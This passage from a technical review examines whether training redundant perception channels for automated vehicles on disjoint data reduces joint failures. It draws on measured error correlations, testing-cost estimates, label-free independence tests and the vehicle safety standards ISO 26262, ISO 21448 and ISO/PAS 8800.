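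The alternative would be a second channel trained in region A. If it also fails on 2% of inputs and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the first, both fail on about 1% of inputs. Using the channel from region B instead gives a lower joint failure probability only if that channel is right on more than about half of the inputs that the first channel gets wrong. Its other errors don't affect the joint failure probability, but they do cause disagreements. If both pairs have about the same joint failure probability, the pair with the channel from region B disagrees on 10% of inputs and the pair from region A on about 2%, so a fail-safe system using the channel from region B would have to stop about five times as often.

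A weaker channel can reduce joint failures even if averaging its output with the other channel's lowers accuracy. The most accurate network that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues paired with the ResNet-50 classified 90.2% of the test images correctly on its own, but averaging the two networks' outputs reduced this to 89.0%. Yet by the same calculation as before, the ResNet-50 was right on about a fifth of the images that the better network got wrong. A developer who judged the weaker channel by the accuracy of the average would reject it, although it might be useful in a vehicle that brakes when either channel detects a pedestrian.

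The cause of a regional difference also matters. A detector trained in Germany may draw its boxes too small around most American cars. It would then make many errors on ordinary cars that a detector trained in the United States would get right, so the two would appear to fail differently. This difference gives no reason to expect the German detector to recognise the unusual vehicles that the American one misses.

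To measure the benefit, a developer could train two channels on data from each of two regions, using equal amounts of data and different seeds. The developer could then test all four on new data from the region of use and estimate the joint failure probability for same-region pairs and for mixed pairs. Repeating the experiment with two fleets in one city would show how much differences in cameras and upload rules contribute to the benefit when the streets are the same.

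### Combining two sources or keeping them apart

A developer with data from two regions still has to decide whether to train each channel on a different region or both channels on all the data. The benefit of having a second source is easy to confuse with the benefit of keeping it separate.

In the earlier blind-spot example, each of the two sources lacked a different kind of input that made up 0.1% of use. If each channel learns from a different source, about 2.8 inputs per million cause a joint failure. If both channels learn from both sources, neither has a blind spot, because each source fills the other's gap. Joint failures then fall to 1 per million, and each channel's own failure probability falls from 0.0019 to 0.001. If a tenth of each blind spot lies within the other, there are about 84 joint failures per million when the channels learn from separate sources and about 82 when both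 learn from both.

This is the same argument that made splitting one pool unattractive, and it again assumes that extra data never do harm. Some evidence supports it here. Sanchez and colleagues found that training on several lidar datasets together improved accuracy by 5.3% over training on any single dataset, and improved performance on unfamiliar data by more than 10%. Similarly, adding ImageNet's labels to the training data of CLIP, ALIGN and BiT made their errors more like the ResNet-50's but less frequent.

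Training each channel on a different source becomes valuable when one source contains a systematic fault. Suppose the labelling guide for source A is wrong about a kind of input that makes up 0.1% of those seen in use, and a network trained on those labels gets such inputs wrong 90% of the time. There are about 811 joint failures per million inputs if both channels learn the mistake, compared with about 2 if only one does. Training both channels on the combined sources might cause fewer than 811, because the correct labels from source B would partly counteract the wrong ones.

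This protection requires separate labelling as well as separate recording. If one company labels both fleets' recordings from the same guide, both channels learn the same labelling mistakes.

### Different views and measurements

Data for the two channels can also differ in what the sensor records. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors with 3D-MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits as three-dimensional shapes. They rotated the shapes by five different angles, flattened each view into a two-dimensional image and trained one network on each view. All five networks learned from the same 10,000 digits, with the same labels but different images.

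The average error correlation among the five digit networks was 0.24, far lower than the 0.67 for five networks that read letters from identical images. The digit networks were also much less accurate, at 70% to 82% each, compared with about 91% for the letter networks. All five digit networks were wrong on about 3% of the digits, compared with 0.09% if they had failed independently. All five letter networks were wrong on about 4% of the letters.

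Going from one network to five reduced the failure probability about eightfold with different views and about twofold with identical images. The two experiments used different tasks, so the views may not explain the whole difference. Gottschalk and colleagues did not report the natural comparison, five networks that all saw the digits from the same angle. Adding their penalty for shared errors hardly helped when the views differed. With the penalty weighted at λ = 10, ρ fell only to 0.22 and most networks became less accurate.

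Tumer and Ghosh's *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification* tested different features of the same signal on an older sonar task. Networks trained on 496 examples had to identify four underwater objects. One set of 25 features mainly described the signal's frequencies, and another set of 24 consisted largely of reflection coefficients. Tumer and Ghosh estimated the correlation between the errors in the networks' numerical outputs.

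| What differed between the two networks | Estimated correlation of output errors |
|---|---|
| Training run | 0.77 to 0.89 |
| Type of network | 0.21 and 0.38 |
| Set of features | −0.06 and −0.21 |

These values are not error correlations in the sense of ρ, because they measure how far each output is from the ideal one and not whether the answer is wrong. Tumer and Ghosh used them to predict the benefit of averaging. If N networks have unbiased outputs whose errors have correlation δ, averaging multiplies the avoidable part of the error rate by

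(1 + δ(N − 1)) / N.

For seven networks, this factor is 0.82 with δ = 0.79 and 0.14 with δ = 0. The measured error rates fit this pattern. One of the two network types had an error rate of 6.8% on the first feature set and 10.9% on the second. Averaging seven such networks on the first set gave an error rate of 6.0%, and averaging seven spread over both sets gave 3.4%.

Tumer and Ghosh calculated both feature sets from the same recordings, so a faulty microphone or a weak echo would have affected both. Their experiment is therefore closer to the census networks with disjoint features than to a vehicle with two sensors.

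Small differences in the inputs do not make models' errors independent. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* trained eight models to predict Californian house prices, each without one of the input variables. Any two models still shared most of their variables, and their errors were moderately to strongly correlated. The correlations were highest among models that lacked either the age of the houses, the number of rooms, the population or the number of households. Presumably the remaining variables contained much of the same information as the missing one.

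### Two cameras and two networks

Machida, in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, models a vehicle in which the second channel can have a different network, a different camera or both. Let f₁ and f₂ be the networks' failure probabilities, with f₁ no larger than f₂. The model has two further parameters:

- α is the share of the first network's failures on which the second network also fails when given the same image.
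- β is the probability that the first network fails on the second camera's image, given that it fails on the first camera's image.

Two networks with one camera fail together with probability αf₁, and one network with two cameras with probability βf₁. For two networks with a camera each, Machida separates two cases. Suppose the first network fails on its own image. With probability β it would also fail on the other camera's image, and the second network then fails on that image with probability α. With probability 1 − β the first network would get the other image right, and the second network then fails at its average rate on such images. Together these give

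joint failure probability = f₁ × [βα + (1 − β)(f₂ − αf₁)/(1 − f₁)].

If both networks fail on 20% of images, α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, two networks with one camera fail together on 10% of inputs, and one network with two cameras fails on 8%. Two networks with two cameras fail on 5.5%, compared with 4% under independence. (A shortened formula at the end of Machida's derivation omits a factor and would give 6%.)

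A second camera does not always help in this model. If the two networks never fail on the same image (α = 0), one camera gives no joint failures but two cameras give 3%, because the two images can be difficult for different reasons. With these numbers, the second camera reduces joint failures only if α is above 0.2, its value under independence. Networks trained on the same task usually have a much higher α, so this exception is unlikely to matter in practice.

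Machida assumes the values of α and β, and the paper contains no measurements. Machida also treats the second image as typical of the images the first network gets wrong, or of those it gets right. This assumption can fail in real scenes. If a van hides most of a pedestrian from both cameras, both images are harder than typical ones, and the two networks fail together more often than the formula predicts.

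### Cameras, radar and lidar

Physically different sensors have different weaknesses. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting a radar, and a radar's coarse picture makes it hard to tell a stopped car from a metal sign. A camera can help detect small objects that reflect too few laser pulses for lidar. These are good reasons to expect less dependence between different sensor types than between two cameras, but Gottschalk and colleagues warn that their results with digits do not directly apply to such sensors.

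Measurements of overlap in driving data do not fill this gap. Zhou and colleagues studied the public driving datasets nuScenes and Argoverse 2, in which cameras with overlapping views often record the same object. When they removed some duplicate labels from nuScenes and retrained a detector, its score (a measure of how many objects it finds and how precisely) rose from 0.66 to 0.70 in one overlap region and by 0.02 to 0.03 in two others. The score hardly changed on Argoverse 2. They also found substantial overlap between the objects visible to cameras and to lidar, so two channels with different sensors often have the chance to detect the same object, but this does not show how often both miss it.

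Mobileye bases its case for self-driving cars on this kind of redundancy, which it calls True Redundancy. One subsystem uses only cameras, another uses only radar and lidar, and each is meant to perceive the surroundings well enough to drive without the other. Mobileye argues that it can validate the two subsystems separately, with far less driving than a single combined system would need.

The argument requires failures to be almost independent. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how many labelled camera frames a developer would need to show that automated driving is safer than human driving. In their most favourable scenario, a direct test needs 1.5 trillion frames. Two subsystems with independent errors reduce this to about 52 million, but an error correlation of 0.01 raises it to about 37 billion. They also calculated that showing the correlation is low enough takes about as many frames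 as the direct test.

The subsystems could be that independent, but different sensors alone do not establish it. Both subsystems are exposed to the same snowstorm and the same pedestrian hidden behind a van. They may also share a definition of what counts as an obstacle. If a developer uses camera images to help label lidar recordings, an object that is invisible in the images can be missing from both sets of labels. The lidar channel may then learn to ignore an object it could have detected.

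A direct measurement would record the objects each subsystem misses on the same drives and count those that both miss. It would need a reference independent of both subsystems, such as staged scenes with known object positions. Otherwise, the objects that both miss, which are the most important failures, would probably be missing from the reference too and would not be counted.

### Measured dependence compared

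The table groups the results by what differs between the channels. Tasks and error rates vary between studies even where the measure is the same, so only values from the same study can be compared directly.

| What differs | Source | Measured dependence | Comparable with ρ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues | 0.76 | Yes |
| Architecture | Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues | 0.60 to 0.71 | Yes |
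| Records, by a random split | Gottschalk and colleagues | 0.58 (letters), 0.66 (CIFAR-10) | Yes, for small networks |
| Groups of records, by a grouped split | None | Not measured | |
| Dataset, objective and scale | Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues | 0.37 to 0.54 | Yes, but the changes came together |
| Company (calculations) | Herambourg and colleagues | 0.38 to 0.65 | Same measure, but error rates of 37% to 55% |
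| Company (forecasts) | Spiro | 0.74 to 0.82 | No, both errors contain the outcome |
| Company (faces, speech, reviews) | Toups and colleagues | All three wrong on 13% to 67% of the best service's errors | No, three channels |
| Region or fleet | None | Only accuracy measured | |
| View of the same digit | Gottschalk and colleagues | 0.24 on average | Yes, at error rates of 18% to 30% |
| Features of the same sonar signal | Tumer and Ghosh | −0.21 and −0.06 | No, errors in numerical outputs |
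| Measurements of the same engine | Sharkey and Sharkey | Three quarters within 0.05 of zero, highest 0.77 | Yes, but with five or six errors per network |
| Camera and radar or lidar | None | Not measured | |

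## Disjoint data as evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions* defines an argument as a series of claims meant to establish a conclusion. For a vehicle with two perception channels, one claim may be that the channels rarely fail together, and the developer may offer disjoint training data as evidence.

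If a developer can support this claim, each channel has to meet a much weaker target than the whole system, so testing takes far less driving. A standard may also allow each channel a lower integrity level, the grade that determines how strict the development methods must be.

### How much testing independence would save

Gottschalk and colleagues based their testing calculations on German traffic in 2019, when human drivers covered at least 250 million kilometres per fatal accident. In their most favourable scenario, automated driving must be ten times safer than this, and perception may account for half of the remaining risk. The tolerated failure rate, p_tol, is then 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per kilometre. For this scenario, they also assume that one labelled camera frame every ten metres is enough.

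Suppose the test vehicles drive N kilometres without a fatal failure. If the true failure rate were p_tol per kilometre, the probability of this would be (1 − p_tol)^N. For this probability to be below 5%, N must be at least −ln(0.05)/p_tol, or about 3/p_tol, which is 15 billion kilometres or 1.5 trillion frames.

If two channels fail independently, their joint failure probability is the square of one channel's. The developer only has to show that each channel's failure probability is below √p_tol, about one failure in 70,000 kilometres. Both results must hold, so each test gets half of the 5% allowance and needs −ln(0.025)/√p_tol, about 260,000 kilometres. Two separate test sets of that length together contain 52 million frames.

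At ρ = 0.01, the dependence term in the joint-failure formula dominates, so each channel's failure rate can be at most 100 times p_tol. The table shows the effect on the number of frames. The costs use the lowest estimate by Gottschalk and colleagues, €0.775 per frame, which assumes five minutes' work at about the German minimum wage. The row for ρ = 0.58 applies their formula to the correlation they measured for letter classifiers trained on disjoint data.

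| What the developer assumes | Labelled frames | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (direct test of the whole system) | 1.5 trillion | €1.2 trillion |
| Two independent channels | 52 million | €40 million |
| Two channels, ρ = 0.01 | 37 billion | €29 billion |
| Two channels, ρ = 0.58 | 2.1 trillion | €1.7 trillion |
| Three independent channels | 1.5 million | €1.2 million |
| Three channels, correlations of 0.01 | 5 billion | €4 billion |

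At ρ = 0.58, testing the two channels separately takes more frames than testing the pair directly, because each channel needs its own test set. Using one test set for both would reduce the total to about 1.1 trillion.

The figure of 52 million frames for independent channels also depends on what counts as failing together. It comes from treating each kilometre as one trial, so two channels fail together if both fail in the same kilometre. If they had to fail on the same frame, the same formula would give about 5 million frames.

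The developer still has to show that ρ is low enough. The independent calculation is roughly right only if ρ is no larger than about √p_tol. When the true correlation is zero, an estimate of ρ from N trials has a standard error of about 1/√N. For a chosen confidence level with normal quantile z, the developer therefore needs z/√N ≤ √p_tol, which gives

N ≈ z²/p_tol.

For one-sided 95% confidence, z² is 2.7, so this test takes about 13.5 billion kilometres, compared with 15 billion for the direct test. The distances are close because knowing ρ this precisely amounts to knowing that the joint failure probability is near p_tol, and the direct test measures that same probability. Redundancy therefore saves testing only if the developer can justify independence by some means other than counting failures.

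### Testing for dependence without labels

Labelling accounts for most of the cost in these calculations, so a test that could detect dependence using unlabelled recordings would be valuable. In *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020) developed two such tests for binary classifiers.

Three classifiers can answer in eight patterns, from AAA to BBB. Let π be the share of inputs that truly belong to A, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be classifier i's accuracy on A and on B. If the classifiers' errors are independent within each class, the pattern ABA occurs with frequency

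π a₁(1 − a₂)a₃ + (1 − π)(1 − b₁)b₂(1 − b₃).

The other patterns have similar formulas. The eight frequencies add up to one, so they give seven independent equations for the seven unknowns. The equations have two solutions that differ in which class is called A. Choosing between them requires outside knowledge, such as knowing that the classifiers are usually right.

The first test uses the fact that π is a ratio of two whole numbers in any finite sample. The formula for π contains a square root, and if the result is irrational, the errors cannot have been independent in that sample. But real samples nearly always contain some correlation, so the test flags almost any set of classifiers, and it does not measure how strong the dependence is. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its practical use.

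The second test needs four classifiers. It solves the equations for each of the four possible trios and compares the answers. If the trios give different accuracies for the same classifier, some of the errors are dependent. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues conjecture that the answers match only if all correlations between two or three classifiers are zero. They report supporting experiments on three benchmark tasks but have not proved the conjecture for classifiers. The results of both tests apply only to the sample tested and do not support predictions about other roads or weather.

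In the census experiment described earlier, Corrada-Emmanuel also used the equations to estimate error rates from the votes alone. In one test, the method estimated that 8.9% of the people had no job. The true share was 10%, and a majority vote would have given 17.9%. The estimates imply that all three networks were wrong about 257 people, and the actual number was 279. This accuracy depends on the networks being nearly independent, and Corrada-Emmanuel points out that nothing guarantees a task will allow three such classifiers.

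These methods use only the classifiers' votes, so they cannot detect the most dangerous kind of joint failure, in which a blind spot makes all channels give the same wrong answer. Suppose the three classifiers' errors on a sample are independent. If 20 of the inputs that all three labelled B actually belonged to A, there would be 20 more joint failures, but the votes and every calculation based on them would stay the same.

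Gottschalk and colleagues mention another approach, in which a stronger network supplies provisional labels and the developer checks a moderate number of them by hand. This can reveal errors that the channels share, but only if the stronger network does not make them too. It may well make them if it was trained on the same data pool or shares a backbone with the channels.

### What the standards cover

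ISO 26262 is the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. Its Part 9 covers the conditions for lowering integrity levels, and includes a clause on dependent failures and an annex with a framework for identifying them (ISO, 2018). The safety certification company exida, describing the 2011 edition, explains that the analyst checks whether a single event or cause could violate a safety goal by affecting elements that should be independent.

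This analysis clearly covers a power supply that feeds both channels. It is less clear whether it covers a shared gap in the training data, because Part 9, according to its scope, "does not address the nominal performance of E/E systems" (electrical and electronic systems). Such a gap can cause both networks to miss a pedestrian even when they run exactly as programmed.

In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They argue from this experience that ISO 26262 assumes developers can correct every error they find, which is unrealistic for perception.

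Werling and colleagues also read the standard as ruling out the second kind of credit, a lower integrity level for each redundant channel. ISO 26262 lets a developer meet a requirement at the highest integrity level, D, with two elements built to level B. The elements must be "sufficiently independent", and each must satisfy the original requirement on its own. Werling and colleagues conclude that perception channels do not meet the second condition, because no channel detects every object with certainty. In their example, each channel therefore keeps its original integrity level despite the redundancy. Separating the training data more thoroughly would not change this.

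ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when perception or decision-making performs poorly even though nothing is broken. Werling and colleagues find it vague on how to turn a risk target for the vehicle into targets for its components. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. Its scope includes "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements" (ISO, 2024), and it has separate clauses on architectural measures and on data. According to Werling and colleagues, it assumes that performance targets for the AI component already exist, and it does not vary its methods with the integrity level.

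UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case, so the developer has to argue for independence and an assessor challenges the argument. Outside the car industry, ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists redundancy, ensembles and diversity among its control measures. A more detailed specification, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, is still in preparation. It will contain examples, and was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

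A developer can cite these documents as reasons to analyse dependence and to use diversity. But the fact that they list diversity as a measure does not show how much risk a particular form of it removes, and training on disjoint parts of one data pool is among the weakest forms.

### Modelling the common factors

The BMW framework models dependence between channels. Werling and colleagues start with an example in which a vehicle brakes if at least two of its three channels (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the channels miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. After allowing for the small sample, the estimated failure probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the failures are independent, the vote fails with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Supporting the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops.

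This hundredfold reduction comes from assuming that the channels fail independently. If the vote never failed in the 1,000 encounters, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in less than about 0.3% of encounters. A correlation of 0.01 between each pair of channels could raise the estimated failure probability to 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, six times the value under independence. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, on the grounds that the sensors work differently.

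Another of their examples comes close to using disjoint partitions. The three channels use neural networks, which the developer trains on independent datasets from the field to make simultaneous failures less likely. Werling and colleagues don't estimate how much this helps or specify whether "independent" means different records, drives or fleets. The examples are simplified, so they don't show how BMW trained its actual system.

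Werling and colleagues say developers can often reduce the shared causes of poor performance, for instance by using sensors that work on different principles, but cannot eliminate them. Radar and lidar software can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance, so the two problems tend to occur together.

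To include such factors in the risk estimate, the developer works through each hazardous scenario in turn:

1. Experts list conditions that might affect each channel, such as rain, speed or the angle of another vehicle.
2. Test drivers vary these conditions on a test track, and a statistical analysis identifies the ones that matter. A weak factor stays on the list if it affects several channels.
3. The developer builds a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities in which each channel's performance depends on the conditions that affect it.
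4. A simulation draws many random cases from this network and estimates how often people would be injured.

In one example, a vehicle has stopped partly in the lane ahead. The first simulation gave an injury rate about ten times the budget for all scenarios combined. The developer then limited how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the neighbouring lanes, which reduced the risk without relying on better perception.

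This method captures dependence only through conditions that somebody has listed. If no training set contains an overturned lorry, all three channels may miss one even in perfect weather, and the simulation will not include that failure unless the experts considered overturned lorries. The track experiments can help find such gaps because the developer can stage scenes that the fleet never recorded.

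### Guidance that names training data

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield and Fletcher, 2020) collects technical notes from the TIGARS project. In one note that gives advice on redundancy, *Mitigating potential deviations*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov list different training sets among the practicable ways to make networks diverse, along with different software tools and network architectures. They also write that "independence of failures should not be assumed" and that developers should base their view of failure correlation on experimental data where possible.

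The guidance therefore supports separate training sets as a design measure, but not as proof that the networks fail independently. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend weighing the benefits of diversity against the added complexity and attack surface. They also advise against having the same team develop and test the networks.

One experiment used a small radio-controlled car with three networks. The first decided whether the car was on a straight or in a corner, and the other two were specialists that steered, one on straights and the other in corners. Offline tests showed a significant improvement over a single network, although the first network sometimes chose the wrong specialist. Only one specialist steers at a time, so neither can catch the other's errors. Dividing the data by type of situation can therefore improve performance without providing redundancy.

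### What a claim of independence would have to show

A developer who relies on disjoint data would need to support several narrower claims, each of which an assessor could try to refute.

| Claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Related records are all in one partition | The unit of splitting (such as drive, area or day) and the rule for assigning it | One street or drive in both partitions |
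| Few near-duplicates cross the split | A search of the whole pool, with hand-checked thresholds and the rate that remains | Many more matches with a different search method |
| The developer knows what the channels share | A list of common cameras, upload rules, filters, labelling guides, labelling models, backbones and training software | A shared step missing from the list |
| The channels seldom fail together in use | Joint failures on independently gathered and labelled test data | More joint failures than the safety case allows |
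| The result applies to the current networks | A new count after retraining or a change of sensor | A joint failure that the earlier versions avoided |

The first two claims concern the split itself, and the grouped-split procedure described earlier provides the evidence for them. These claims can rule out particular causes of joint failure, such as one mislabelled scene in both partitions, but they do not quantify the joint failure probability.

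The list of shared steps must include those from before the data pool existed. Two teams may label their partitions separately but use the same purchased labelling model. For each shared item, the developer should either replace it in one channel or test for the failures it could cause. Werling and colleagues, for example, have the developer analyse the training and evaluation software for errors and add measures to prevent any remaining errors from causing safety violations in the vehicle.

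Only the fourth claim can supply a number. The test data should come from another fleet or from staged scenes, and their labellers should use a separate guide, so that the test does not share the pool's gaps or labelling mistakes. The test report should include the number of joint failures, each channel's own failures, and the number of separate drives or scenes. The last count is needed because fifty consecutive frames in which both channels miss the same pedestrian are closer to one joint failure than to fifty.

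The last claim is necessary because retraining can introduce new faults even when average accuracy improves, as Bloomfield and colleagues warn. Retraining can also undo the separation between the channels' training data if both receive the same new recordings after an incident.

### Partial credit or none

These sources differ in how much weight they would give to separate training data before anyone has counted joint failures, but none recommends assuming that learned channels fail independently.

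The BMW framework and the TIGARS guidance both treat disjoint training data as one useful measure among several. One argument for it is that engineers already accept this kind of evidence for ordinary software. Werling and colleagues note that no statistical method for proving software reliable is broadly accepted, so standards prescribe development practices that have worked in past projects. Disjoint training data could have a similar role, but it has no comparable record of success. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues, joint failures were more frequent with disjoint data than with shared data.

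Wen, Mendonça and colleagues argue in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* that using several diverse networks avoids a single point of failure. In a driving simulator, they gave the same sensor data to three sizes of the object detector YOLOv5 and deliberately corrupted the weights of some of them. A vote among the three could tolerate one corrupted network. This is good evidence that redundancy protects against memory faults and some attacks, and this protection does not require separate training data. But Wen and colleagues did not measure how often the intact detectors miss the same objects, so their result does not support a claim about training data.

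Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that the correlations they measured would allow at most a tenfold reduction in testing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, raise a more basic objection. Their approach requires a nearly complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would trust the networks as little as possible and guard them with simpler systems, some conventionally engineered. A second network trained on other data is no easier to understand than the first, so it could not serve as such a guard.

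If a safety case multiplies the two channels' failure probabilities, it is unsafe to give credit for disjoint training data without measuring how often the channels fail together, because the second channel might fail on nearly every input on which the first fails. Some credit seems reasonable if the case argues only that one corrupted batch of recordings cannot directly affect both channels, since the developer can demonstrate this by showing which records were assigned to each channel, but the credit applies only to that fault.

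A developer can also measure a modest benefit without the billions of kilometres needed to demonstrate full independence. Suppose the developer claims that the second channel catches at least 90% of the first one's failures. A channel that caught only 90% would catch 29 separate failures in a row with probability 0.9²⁹, or about 5%, so a run of 29 catches supports the claim with 95% confidence. If the first channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000 encounters, collecting 29 failures takes about 29,000 encounters. The developer would need about 3,000 failures, and so 3 million encounters, to show that the second channel misses no more than 0.1% of the first one's failures, the rate that independence would imply for two equally good channels.

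Disproving independence takes much less data. The first channel will fail about five times in 5,000 encounters. If the second channel fails in half of the cases where the first one does, there is a 97% chance that at least one of those five will be a joint failure.
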